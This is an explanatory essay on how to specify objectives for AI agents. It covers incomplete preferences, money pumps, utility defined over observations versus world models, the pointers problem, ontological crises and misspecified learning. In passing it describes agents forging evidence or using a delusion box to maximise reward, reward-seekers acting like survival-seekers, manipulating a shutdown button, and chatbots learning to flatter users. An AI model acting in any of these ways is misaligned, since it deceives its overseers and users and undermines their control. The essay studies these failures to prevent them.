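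The agent can act when one option is likely enough to be best and otherwise ask a supervisor. But if the designer gives each ranking a utility function and averages these functions, weighted by probability, the result is again a single complete ranking, which is certain to violate a condition.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. This is unproven, and power may be useful under every ranking the agent considers possible.

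### Bringing in a person

Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that the options in a hard choice are often "on a par". They are comparable and similar in overall value, but they differ in kind, and neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Chang argues that present systems allow only three outputs: choose one option, choose the other or flip a coin. Chang proposes a fourth, in which the system labels the choice as hard and sends it to people.

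In Chang's example, a hiring system finds two top candidates. Arun is more productive, and Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The system reports a hard choice to the hiring committee. If the committee commits itself to productivity as a value of the firm, the system makes the smallest change to its weights that puts Arun ahead. This change also makes some later choices easy that would otherwise have been hard. The committee may instead pick Arun without making that commitment, in which case the system records the decision but continues to treat similar choices as hard.

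Chang insists that the commitment must be real. On this view, committing to something can give it new value, so even a perfect prediction of what the committee would decide could not replace the decision. A designer who doubts this can still use the fourth output to send difficult cases to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project to develop the framework.

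The proposal makes the system slower and less autonomous. Chang accepts this and takes it as a sign that AI is less suitable where hard choices are common. Wang objects that handing every hard choice to the driver of a self-driving car would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. The system must also recognise hard choices before it can refer them. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably distinguish a missing ranking from indifference or uncertainty, which would make it difficult to train a system on their answers.

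### The money pump

The main argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the owner of the egg also has $1, and doesn't rank the album against either the egg alone or the egg plus the dollar. A dealer offers the album for the egg and the dollar, then offers the egg alone for the album. The owner has no preference against either trade, but making both leaves the owner with the egg and without the dollar.

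However, the owner may decline the second trade, and the dealer has then merely swapped one item for another. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore constructs a sequence in which a cautious owner must pay. In a version with the egg and album, the owner starts with the egg and $2 and knows all four offers in advance:

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
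| 1 | Egg and $1, and trading ends | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg alone, and trading ends | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album and $1, and trading ends | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album alone | Egg and $2 |

The owner reasons backwards from offer 4, where neither result is better and the owner might take either. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending with the album alone, with no chance of anything the owner prefers to the album and $1. A cautious owner would accept offer 3. At offer 2, the owner is then effectively choosing between the egg alone and the album with $1, and might again take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks ending with the egg alone, with no chance of anything the owner prefers to the egg and $1. So the owner accepts offer 1 and loses $1, although refusing all four offers would have cost nothing.

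Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The owner who gave up the egg and $1 for the album would refuse to take back the egg alone. In the longer sequence, an owner who refused the album with $1 would not later accept the album alone, so the risks that justified paying disappear. Following the rule only requires the agent to choose between options that its preferences leave open, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards.

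*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that a related rule avoids sure losses even under uncertainty. Under this rule, the agent compares whole plans and rejects any that is worse than another available plan.

The drawback of these replies is that the agent's past restricts its present choices. An owner who received the album as a gift may swap it for the egg, but one who gave up the egg and $1 for it may not, although both face the same options. Gustafsson considers this a sunk-cost mistake, because the egg and $1 are no longer available. Thornley's side can answer that the agent has no preference between the remaining options, so it loses nothing by sticking to a plan. But the agent must remember what it turned down, just as the agent booking a return trip had to remember the outbound airline.

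A reader of Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it behaves from then on as if its ranking were complete. Petersen answered that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again. The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to give agents no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Petersen agreed that missing rankings alone don't guarantee that an agent will leave the button alone, because it could still choose a plan that manipulates the button.

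Gambles create another problem, which Lederman illustrates in *Of marbles and matchsticks* with a collector called Mira. She has no preference between keeping her collection as it is and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping it and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. If a coin flip decides which trade she gets, she gains one marble and one matchstick on average, which she would accept if it were certain. Yet she prefers neither result to her current collection. Lederman shows that if Mira values both items linearly and is neutral about risk, she must either prefer the coin flip to keeping her collection or violate the independence axiom.

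### Whether capable systems will have complete rankings

Some AI researchers use money pumps to predict that advanced systems will act as if maximising expected utility, arguing that only such agents are safe from exploitation and that capable systems will avoid it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects this argument as it stands. One problem is that no money pump supports the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but doesn't suffer a sure loss. Bales suspects, contrary to Thornley, that the argument for completeness does work as a prediction of behaviour, but doesn't defend this in detail.

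Bales also doubts that avoiding every possible money pump is worth the effort. To run one, an exploiter must know the agent's preferences and have the right things to trade. The exploiter could instead use lies or threats, which also work on agents that maximise expected utility. Making preferences fully consistent takes computation and training effort that could improve other abilities. Company boards that vote by majority can have cyclic preferences, yet many companies with such boards survive in competitive markets. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation probably pushes capable systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often, but doesn't necessarily make them do so fully.

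Even strong pressure on an agent to rank every outcome would not show that the principal has a complete ranking. The agent would only be filling in comparisons that the principal left open. For example, an agent that values time at a fixed $15 an hour would pay up to $215 extra for flight A over flight B, although the principal considers $3 an hour just as reasonable.

### What the agent does without a ranking

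An agent must do something even when its objective doesn't rank the options. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a supervisor, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option. Each can go wrong. Both flights may sell out while the agent waits or searches. Random choice seems fine to Wang for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student, and Chang rejects it for decisions about placing children in foster care.

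A fixed tie-breaking rule can also turn a partial order back into a complete one. Suppose the agent is choosing between two flights and takes the cheaper one, after allowing for any refund, whenever the better flight depends on which rate from $3 to $15 an hour is used. It then pays for a faster flight only if that flight is better even at $3 an hour, as it would with a single rate of $3. If it takes the faster flight in these cases instead, it acts as if the rate were $15. Whoever writes the tie-breaking rule therefore sets the rate that the principal declined to choose.

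## Making the function refer to the world and not to sensor readings

A principal who has ranked every flight still has to specify what counts as having booked one. The agent sees only what appears on its screen, not the reservation itself, so the easiest function to write scores observations. For example, it could assign 1 if a confirmation email for flight A is in the inbox and 0 otherwise. An agent that can write to the inbox can then get the full score by forging the email.

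### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with an imaginary device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a small program, and the box runs that program on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau asked which of four ideal learning agents would use the box:

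- **A reward-seeking agent** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step.
- **A goal-seeking agent** scores once, when its observations pass some test, and scores more for passing sooner. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that passes.
- **A prediction-seeking agent** scores when it predicts its next observation correctly. It has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
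- **A knowledge-seeking agent** scores by ruling out hypotheses about the world. It avoids constant use of the box, because readings it wrote itself tell it nothing about the world outside.

Let P be the probability the reward-seeking agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the maximum reward of 1 at every step if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% if r is 0.5, and 91% if r is 0.9. An agent that expects high reward without using the box needs more evidence that the box exists before it switches, but it can get that evidence by exploring.

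The reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case in which the environment can alter the agent's code, that the best policy for such an agent is the same as for one that only wants to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and the only remaining threat is losing the program that keeps it there. These are informal arguments about agents too powerful for any computer to run, but the flaw doesn't depend on that power, because when the score depends only on observations, changing the observations is as good as changing the world.

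### Scoring the model instead

Hibbard avoids this by scoring the states of the model that the agent infers from its history, rather than the observations themselves. To favor short models that explain the history well, the agent multiplies the probability that each candidate model gives to the history by 2^(−L), where L is the model's length, and chooses the model with the highest result.

In the flight example, the function would give 1 to states in which the airline holds a valid reservation. The email is then only evidence of a reservation. Because the model also covers the agent's own actions, it predicts that forging an email will put an email in the inbox but no reservation in the airline's system, so the function gives forgery a 0.

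In one of Hibbard's worked examples, the agent essentially has to guess the position of a switch. The switch takes a random position every four steps and stays there in between. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position. It can see the switch but can also overwrite its own reading. During a training period, it overwrites the reading for a step or two and then stops, and the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the reading must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the switch.

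The utility function refers to that variable. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that always overwrites its reading averages 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its sensors working.

That reason depends on the world being partly unpredictable because, as Hibbard points out, an agent with a correct model of a fully predictable world has no further need to observe it. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two small examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The approach also depends on an accurate model, and Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the utility function must therefore change as the model improves.

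### Matching a specification to a learned model

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment.

If the designer knows the world completely, as in chess, the model can be part of the agent from the start, and the utility function can refer directly to positions on the board.

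If the designer knows the agent's environment only partly, as with the physical world, they must first define the utility function in terms of descriptions of things in it. The designer knows that the world contains people, companies and aeroplanes, but not how the agent's model will represent them. The agent must later match each description to some structure in its model, a step that Hibbard calls binding.

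A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't specify a model-based utility function, because there is nothing to describe. Hibbard argues that other kinds of function also require knowledge of the environment. A reward signal that reliably guides the agent already encodes a great deal of it, and a goal defined on observations requires the designer to know which observations are good signs.

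Hibbard's example of a description is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent has to find John Smith in its model, perhaps from a name, an address and some photographs, and then find the part of the model that represents his health. In a simpler example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent sees two on/off readings that repeat a pattern seven steps long. Two on/off variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the model needs a third variable, which is the one that matches the description.

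The description would match nothing if the world had no hidden variable, and would be ambiguous if it had two. Hibbard says an agent that finds no match may fail, or may keep learning in the hope of finding one. The binding can also change as the agent learns more.

Hibbard assumes that algorithms for matching descriptions to models exist but doesn't explain how they would work, which is the hardest part for an agent in the physical world. A designer can at least detect a missing match. But an agent that matches the description to a different John Smith, or matches "healthy" to "has not seen a doctor this year", earns a high score for the wrong thing.

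### The pointers problem

The principal also has only a model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values are mostly about latent variables, which people infer and never observe directly. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, not about the light reaching their eyes. They also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they may never find out.

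Wentworth's main example is an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the pictures don't show. The person ranks that world about the same as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves, probably through news reports, the person ranks those worlds low. The system may then conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

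Watching what the person does is no solution. For any utility function over latent variables, Wentworth shows how to construct one over observations and actions that leads to the same behaviour:

u′(observations, actions) = expected value of u(latent variables), given those observations and actions

Suppose a principal scores a valid ticket at 1 and believes that 98% of confirmation emails are genuine. This principal makes the same choices as someone who cares only about emails and scores each one at 0.98. An assistant that learns from choices alone can't tell which of the two it is working for. The difference matters once the assistant can produce emails in a way the principal hasn't thought of.

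A person's choices also don't show how much they value things they can't affect. Someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger, because making a decision only requires comparing the parts of the world that it changes.

Wentworth's problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to a variable in a person's model. Trying to make an agent pursue such a variable can fail in three ways.

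**The agent's model may lack a concept that the utility function uses.** Someone may value the happiness of ghosts. An agent that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but in a model without ghosts their happiness isn't defined. The same problem arises when an agent replaces its own model with one that lacks the old concepts. Wentworth doesn't expect this to happen with every concept. Trees, for example, recur all over the Earth, and examining one gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably notice the pattern.

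Abram Demski, whose earlier writing gave the problem its name, commented on the essay that designers shouldn't impose a translation between the two models, because what to do when something a person values has no counterpart in the other model depends on that person's own preferences. People have often found that something they valued didn't exist, and they have views about how to adjust. For example, a family whose morality rests on pleasing its ancestors' ghosts might keep the same values on a new basis or give some of them up. An agent should learn which responses people would endorse on reflection.

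Demski also argued that the agent should learn the person's standards for deciding what to believe, along with their values. If an AI system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the system may make plans that the person rejects, even if it has a perfect copy of their utility function. If the person would trust the system's model, using their standards does no harm, because an agent reasoning from those standards would trust the model too. Demski means the standards that people would endorse on reflection, since their actual beliefs are often badly wrong.

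In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy added that a person also learns, and that their model is better understood as a starting point that allows for many possible worlds. A utility function would then have to make sense in each of those worlds, so one wrong belief wouldn't make it meaningless. Wentworth still hopes for a general method of matching variables between models, provided that it reports an error when there is no match instead of returning a wrong one.

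A neural network that predicts the world well may represent whether a ticket is valid, but nobody knows which of its huge number of unlabelled values hold that information. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a way to search for a person's goals inside such a network. The method would first identify the person's policy in the model, then favour utility functions that are simple and that this policy serves much better than a randomly chosen one would. It would therefore treat a person's mistake as imperfect pursuit of a simple goal rather than as evidence of a strange one.

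According to the proposal itself, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural-network model. The search could also pick out the wrong agent, such as a chess program or a thermometer, which has a simpler goal than a person and may pursue it more effectively.

In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, Richard Ngo objected that locating the variable may be easy, because a highly capable AI system will understand English and a designer can pick out the right variable by describing it. Ngo separates this from the motivation problem, which is making the system care about that variable. He imagines a long conversation with an alien, after which both sides agree on exactly what "human happiness" refers to but the alien still doesn't care about it.

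Wentworth replied that even if the system contains the right variable, people can't train the system to pursue it unless they know which variable it is or have some other way to point to it. Another commenter noted that "understanding" English can mean two things. A system might connect words to the same things in the world as the speaker does, or it might only be very good at predicting how the speaker will react to words.

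Ngo is right that the alien and the ghosts call for different remedies. A precise sentence may be enough for a system that already carries out any command it understands. But a designer who has to train the system to pursue the goal also needs a training signal, which people can base only on what they can see.

**The agent represents the variable, but the feedback depends on people's estimate of it.** This can happen even if the designer knows exactly where the variable is. Wentworth describes an AI system whose training rewards it whenever a person presses a button. The person promises to press the button in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The system may know what the person wants and still provide a design with harmful side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button. Ranking pictures has the same flaw, because it rewards worlds that look good.

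Having people rank descriptions of the system's possible actions instead may not fix the problem, because people can't work out all the consequences of an action and may predict some wrongly. Some actions may not fit into their models of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. Learned reward models, which predict people's judgements, are open to the same failure if those judgements depend on appearances.

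### Whether trained agents have a model to refer to

Hibbard's agent has an explicit model that its utility function can refer to. Many trained agents have no separate model, only a network that turns observations into actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model.

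Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this last claim. They consider an agent that accepts goals made up of several steps, such as "reach this state, then take this action, then reach that state". For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out how its environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the error in the estimate is at most

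√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the "reserve" button on a booking site works 35% of the time. The agent's first action commits it to pressing the button 20 times and to one of two goals, either that the button works at most k times or that it works more than k times. For k up to 6, the best choice is "more than k", and from 7 onwards it is "at most k". The switch at 7 out of 20 reveals the probability of 35%. An agent could reliably choose the better option only if its policy contained this information.

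The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state, not act randomly, and be good at goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

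They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

This is good evidence that generally capable agents contain information about how their environment works. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that an agent uses this information to plan. It also doesn't recover the agent's own view of the world, unless we assume the agent acts competently according to that view.

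The information may also be poor for rare events. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error for a transition with 50% probability is about 0.11. For a transition with 0.1% probability, it is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without knowing how often a rare disaster happens.

The theorem also offers little guidance on how to find a particular concept inside the agent. Whoever questions the agent must already have a list of the environment's states and be able to state goals in terms of them. For "the ticket is valid" or "John Smith is healthy", writing that list requires solving the binding problem. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about latent variables when it can't see the whole state.

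*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and see only part of the state, provided their chance of success is more than half the best possible. The goals must still refer to the underlying states, even if the agent can't tell when it has reached one. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing how the underlying world works. An agent could therefore be perfect at obtaining confirmation emails and contain no information about whether the tickets are valid.

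## When the agent's model is wrong or is replaced

A utility function that refers to the right things in an agent's model can stop working when the agent finds a better model. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a given temperature. Its model is classical physics, and its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the function then has nothing from which to calculate the temperature. A model's ontology is the set of things and states it contains, and an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a model whose states its utility function doesn't cover.

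A utility function that scores observations would still apply after the agent's model is replaced, because the agent's sensors stay the same, but it would score a forged confirmation email as highly as a real one. De Blanc instead looks for a way to translate the old function into the new model.

### Translating the function

The old and new models have different states, but they share the agent's actions and observations. De Blanc uses these to match the states.

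Each model has a finite set of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state. Let T₀(a) be the old model's matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and A₀ its matrix of observation probabilities. T₁(a) and A₁ are the corresponding matrices for the new model.

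The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state x, a probability distribution over the old states. The new utility of x is the expected old utility:

U′(x) = sum over old states s of φ(s | x) × U(s)

If φ sends x to a single old state, this is simply U(φ(x)).

To find φ, the method also looks for a map ψ from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other:

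T₁(a) ≈ ψ T₀(a) φ and T₀(a) ≈ φ T₁(a) ψ, for every action a

A₁ ≈ A₀ φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ ψ

The expression ψ T₀(a) φ reads from right to left. It translates a new state into the old model, takes the action there and translates the result back. This should give about the same prediction as taking the action in the new model. The second line means that the two models should predict about the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and large when one gives a low probability to something that is likely under the other. A program starts from random maps and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the total mismatch.

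In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
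|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **New utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the third of the four squares, the new utilities would have been 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would have gone to the fourth of the five squares.

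The match is good at the ends, which the agent can see, and poor in the middle. Moving right from new square 2 leads to new square 3. If the agent predicts the same move through the old model, it gets new square 3 with a probability of 28% and new square 4 with a probability of 72%. A goal that depended on telling the middle squares apart would therefore translate badly.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm, because choosing an ontology raises many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. If one model makes an event certain and the other gives it a 50% chance, the divergence is about 0.69 when the first model is treated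 as true and infinite when the second is. A different measure could produce a different map between the models, and so give the agent different goals.

The map also can't add distinctions that the old model lacked. Suppose a booking agent's old model recorded only the day of arrival, and its new model also records the hour. If φ sends every hour of Tuesday to "Tuesday", arriving at noon and arriving at 11 p.m. get the same score, although the principal probably prefers noon.

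### When the old model contained something that doesn't exist

De Blanc's method returns an answer even for Wentworth's ghosts, which don't exist. Temperature is different because it exists even if it isn't a basic ingredient of the universe.

Suppose the old model has two states, one in which an ancestor's ghost is content (utility 1) and one in which it is upset (utility 0). An offering makes the ghost content, and doing nothing leaves its mood unchanged. The agent never observes the mood. The new model has no ghost and only one state, so the method has to set the probability p that this state corresponds to "content". In the old model, three of the four combinations of mood and action lead to a content ghost, so the total mismatch is −3 ln p − ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 3/4.

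The single state therefore gets a utility of 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the agent no longer has a reason to make offerings. The principal might approve of that, but the 0.75 reflects only how many entries in the old model led to contentment. The procedure also gives no warning that the ghost has disappeared, whereas Wentworth wanted a method that reports an error when a variable has no match.

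Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls objectives of this kind "warrantless goals". One example is the goal of finding the sister of someone who has no sister. Another is a medieval agent's goal of fighting disease by hunting witches. When scientists explained heat as the motion of molecules, they could state a law connecting the old category to the new one. Pärnpuu finds it hard to imagine such a law connecting witches to bacteria. De Blanc's map might connect them anyway, if "bacteria present" behaves in the new model much as "witch present" did in the old one. The agent would then attack bacteria, which suits a principal who objected to witches only because they were thought to spread disease.

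An agent may stop working if its model is replaced and its utility function is not translated to fit the new model. The essay *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a hypothetical robot that collects loose change around a house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model supplies particles instead.

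The result can be worse if the function keeps running. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system built to produce diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a nuclear model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it can't find any carbon atoms in the new model, it becomes indifferent between all outcomes in that model, which it considers almost certainly true.

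Suppose the agent gives the new model a probability of 99.9% and the old atomic model 0.1%. Every plan scores 0 under the new model. A plan that would make 10 diamonds under the old model has an expected score of 0.01, and one that would make 20 has an expected score of 0.02. The agent therefore picks the second plan, regardless of what that plan would do to the world as the new model describes it, which is almost certainly the world the agent lives in.

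Even when a concept has an obvious counterpart in the new model, translating it can require a judgement about values. *Ontology identification*, a reference page on the diamond problem, points out that an agent that learns about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Similarly, people who come to think of a person as a brain with certain parts and abilities must decide whether chimpanzees, which have only some of them, count as people. An agent could ask its programmers, but then its definition of "programmer" must also survive the change. These problems may arise long before an agent discovers new physics, since any more efficient way of representing diamonds could break the link to its utility function.

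People seem to manage without a full translation. According to *Ontological crisis in humans*, they keep an everyday model of themselves, other people and objects, and use physics only where it improves a prediction. The essay expresses doubt that this would work in a future with many copies of the same mind or with minds that merge. It also describes losing one's faith as a weak precedent for a successful translation, because someone who stops believing in God keeps the rest of their model. There may be no principled way to translate human values into physics. A commenter thought the problem was instead that too many translations would fit.

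### Utilities for events instead of worlds

New physics causes so much trouble partly because the utility function is supposed to score complete physical descriptions of the world. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) calls this view "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function gives each world a number that a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. If a principal cares about beauty or consciousness, the function must include a way to detect them from the positions of particles.

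Requiring that a program be able to score every history also rules out some simple preferences. In Demski's example, an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. A history is a string of 0s, with a 1 on the day of the press. To score the string of all 0s, a program must stop reading at some point, say after 1,000 days, and return −10. But then it also returns −10 for a history in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001, which should score 10. Wyeth and Hutter require that histories score nearly the same if they agree for long enough, which also excludes this preference.

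Demski's alternative draws on the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which utilities attach to events. An event is a description such as "the passenger has a valid ticket", and it can leave almost everything else open. The theory doesn't need complete worlds, since it may be possible to divide every event further. Its main rule is that an event's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts. If A and B can't both happen,

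U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For example, suppose 30% of valid tickets are refundable and have utility 0.9, while the other 70% are non-refundable and have utility 0.6. Then "a valid ticket" has utility 0.69. The agent can also start with 0.69 and never consider refunds. It can have preferences about tables and tickets as directly as about quarks, so it doesn't have to derive the value of a ticket from particles. Demski finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have a utility function over worlds.

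This removes one cause of ontological crises, because learning about smaller parts no longer makes the old utilities meaningless, but the principal still has to say what the parts are worth. Suppose "a valid ticket" has utility 0.6, and the agent learns that partner airlines accept a quarter of valid tickets, a distinction it had never considered. The rule allows a utility of 0.6 for both kinds of ticket, but it also allows 0.9 for the tickets that partners accept and 0.5 for the rest, since these also average 0.6. The principal faces the same choice with carbon-14. The rule also doesn't determine which patterns in a new model amount to a valid ticket, which is the binding problem again. If the agent concludes that there are no ghosts, "the ghost is content" has probability zero and drops out of every average, whether or not the family would want to honour its ancestors in some other way.

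The button is easier to handle with events, because the agent needs only the probability that it will ever press the button and never has to assign a utility to an infinite history. Suppose the agent starts with a 1/4 probability of never pressing and spreads the remaining 3/4 over the days, giving each day half the probability of the day before. Its expected utility is then 5. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to 3/5 and the expected utility to 2. After two days, they are 3/7 and about −1.4. Pressing at once has a utility of 10, so the agent does that.

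But Demski admits that an agent that gains from each delay might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it. He wanted to develop this approach with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but that method doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether the delay will ever end. The agent's beliefs would be coherent even if it never pressed the button.

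A reviewer commenting under the essay agrees that ontology is a real problem but finds only a hint of a solution. Demski doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or how their utilities change as it learns. The reviewer also gives a case in which events don't help. Someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Each day's press is easy to check, but no program can compute the probability that a press will ever happen. The reviewer doubts that anyone needs such preferences, and mentions infra-Bayesian physicalism, another theory that tackles the ontology problem while keeping a utility function.

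Demski later said that the essay had set up a false dichotomy for illustration by combining separate points about beliefs, utilities and computability. The point about utilities doesn't depend on the other two, so a designer can accept that an agent should value tickets directly without taking a position on infinite histories.

### A model that stays wrong

A designer could prevent ontological crises by allowing the agent to consider only models of a kind the designer understands. *Ontology identification* describes such an agent, which looks for diamonds and can only hypothesize universes made of classical atoms. It can't adopt a nuclear model even when experiments reveal nuclear physics. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to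 make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and it is unclear what it would do in ours.

The agent's models are misspecified. In economics, as *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) explains, this means that someone learns from data while excluding the process that really produces it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the idea to AI systems. Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of results after action a, and let Q_θ(·|a) be the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. The agent's set of hypotheses is misspecified if, for some action a,

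the smallest value of D(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)) over all θ is greater than 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In other words, there is an action for which even the agent's best hypothesis gives the wrong probabilities.

An agent like this keeps learning. With enough data, it settles on the hypotheses whose predictions diverge least, on average, from what actually happens, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. Its beliefs therefore depend on its actions, which in turn depend on its beliefs. A belief and an action that sustain each other form a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that in many learning problems, a decision maker who considers only immediate payoffs can settle on an action only if that action belongs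 to such an equilibrium.

Xu and colleagues use this to explain why chatbots flatter their users. Their chatbot can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and its utility is 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. It has a single hypothesis parameter θ. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and that correcting wins approval with probability 1 − θ, so it can't conceive of a user who likes both. Suppose users really approve of agreement 60% of the time and of corrections 90% of the time:

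| The chatbot's habit | Believed approval for agreeing | Believed approval for correcting | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 60% | 40% | Agree |
| Always corrects | 10% | 90% | Correct |

Both habits are stable. For a mixture of the two, the belief it settles on is

θ* = (share of agreeing) × 0.6 + (share of correcting) × (1 − 0.9)

This exceeds 50% if the chatbot agrees more than 80% of the time. Agreeing then looks better, so the chatbot does it even more. If both true approval rates are below 50%, each habit makes the other look better, so the chatbot switches back and forth. It is certain to learn to correct users only if corrections win approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time. A chatbot with a correct model would only need corrections to win approval more often than agreement does.

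An agent whose utility function is exactly right can still choose badly if its model of the world is wrong. Suppose a principal cares only about arriving on time, and the booking agent's utility is 1 for an on-time arrival and 0 for a late one. Airline X is on time 60% of the time and airline Y 90%, but the agent wrongly assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If it starts with X, it learns the correct rate of 60%, infers 40% for Y and keeps booking X. The principal is then late on 40% of trips instead of 10%, and each additional trip with X tends to make the agent more confident in its false estimate for Y.

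The 50% threshold comes from this one-parameter model, and other mistaken models would fail under other conditions. An agent with a separate rate for each airline could learn both rates by trying both airlines. But some exploration isn't always enough when the hypotheses are wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies agents that use Thompson sampling, where the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it. In one class of cases, the agent permanently settles on one action, determined by chance, and stops testing its beliefs about the other.

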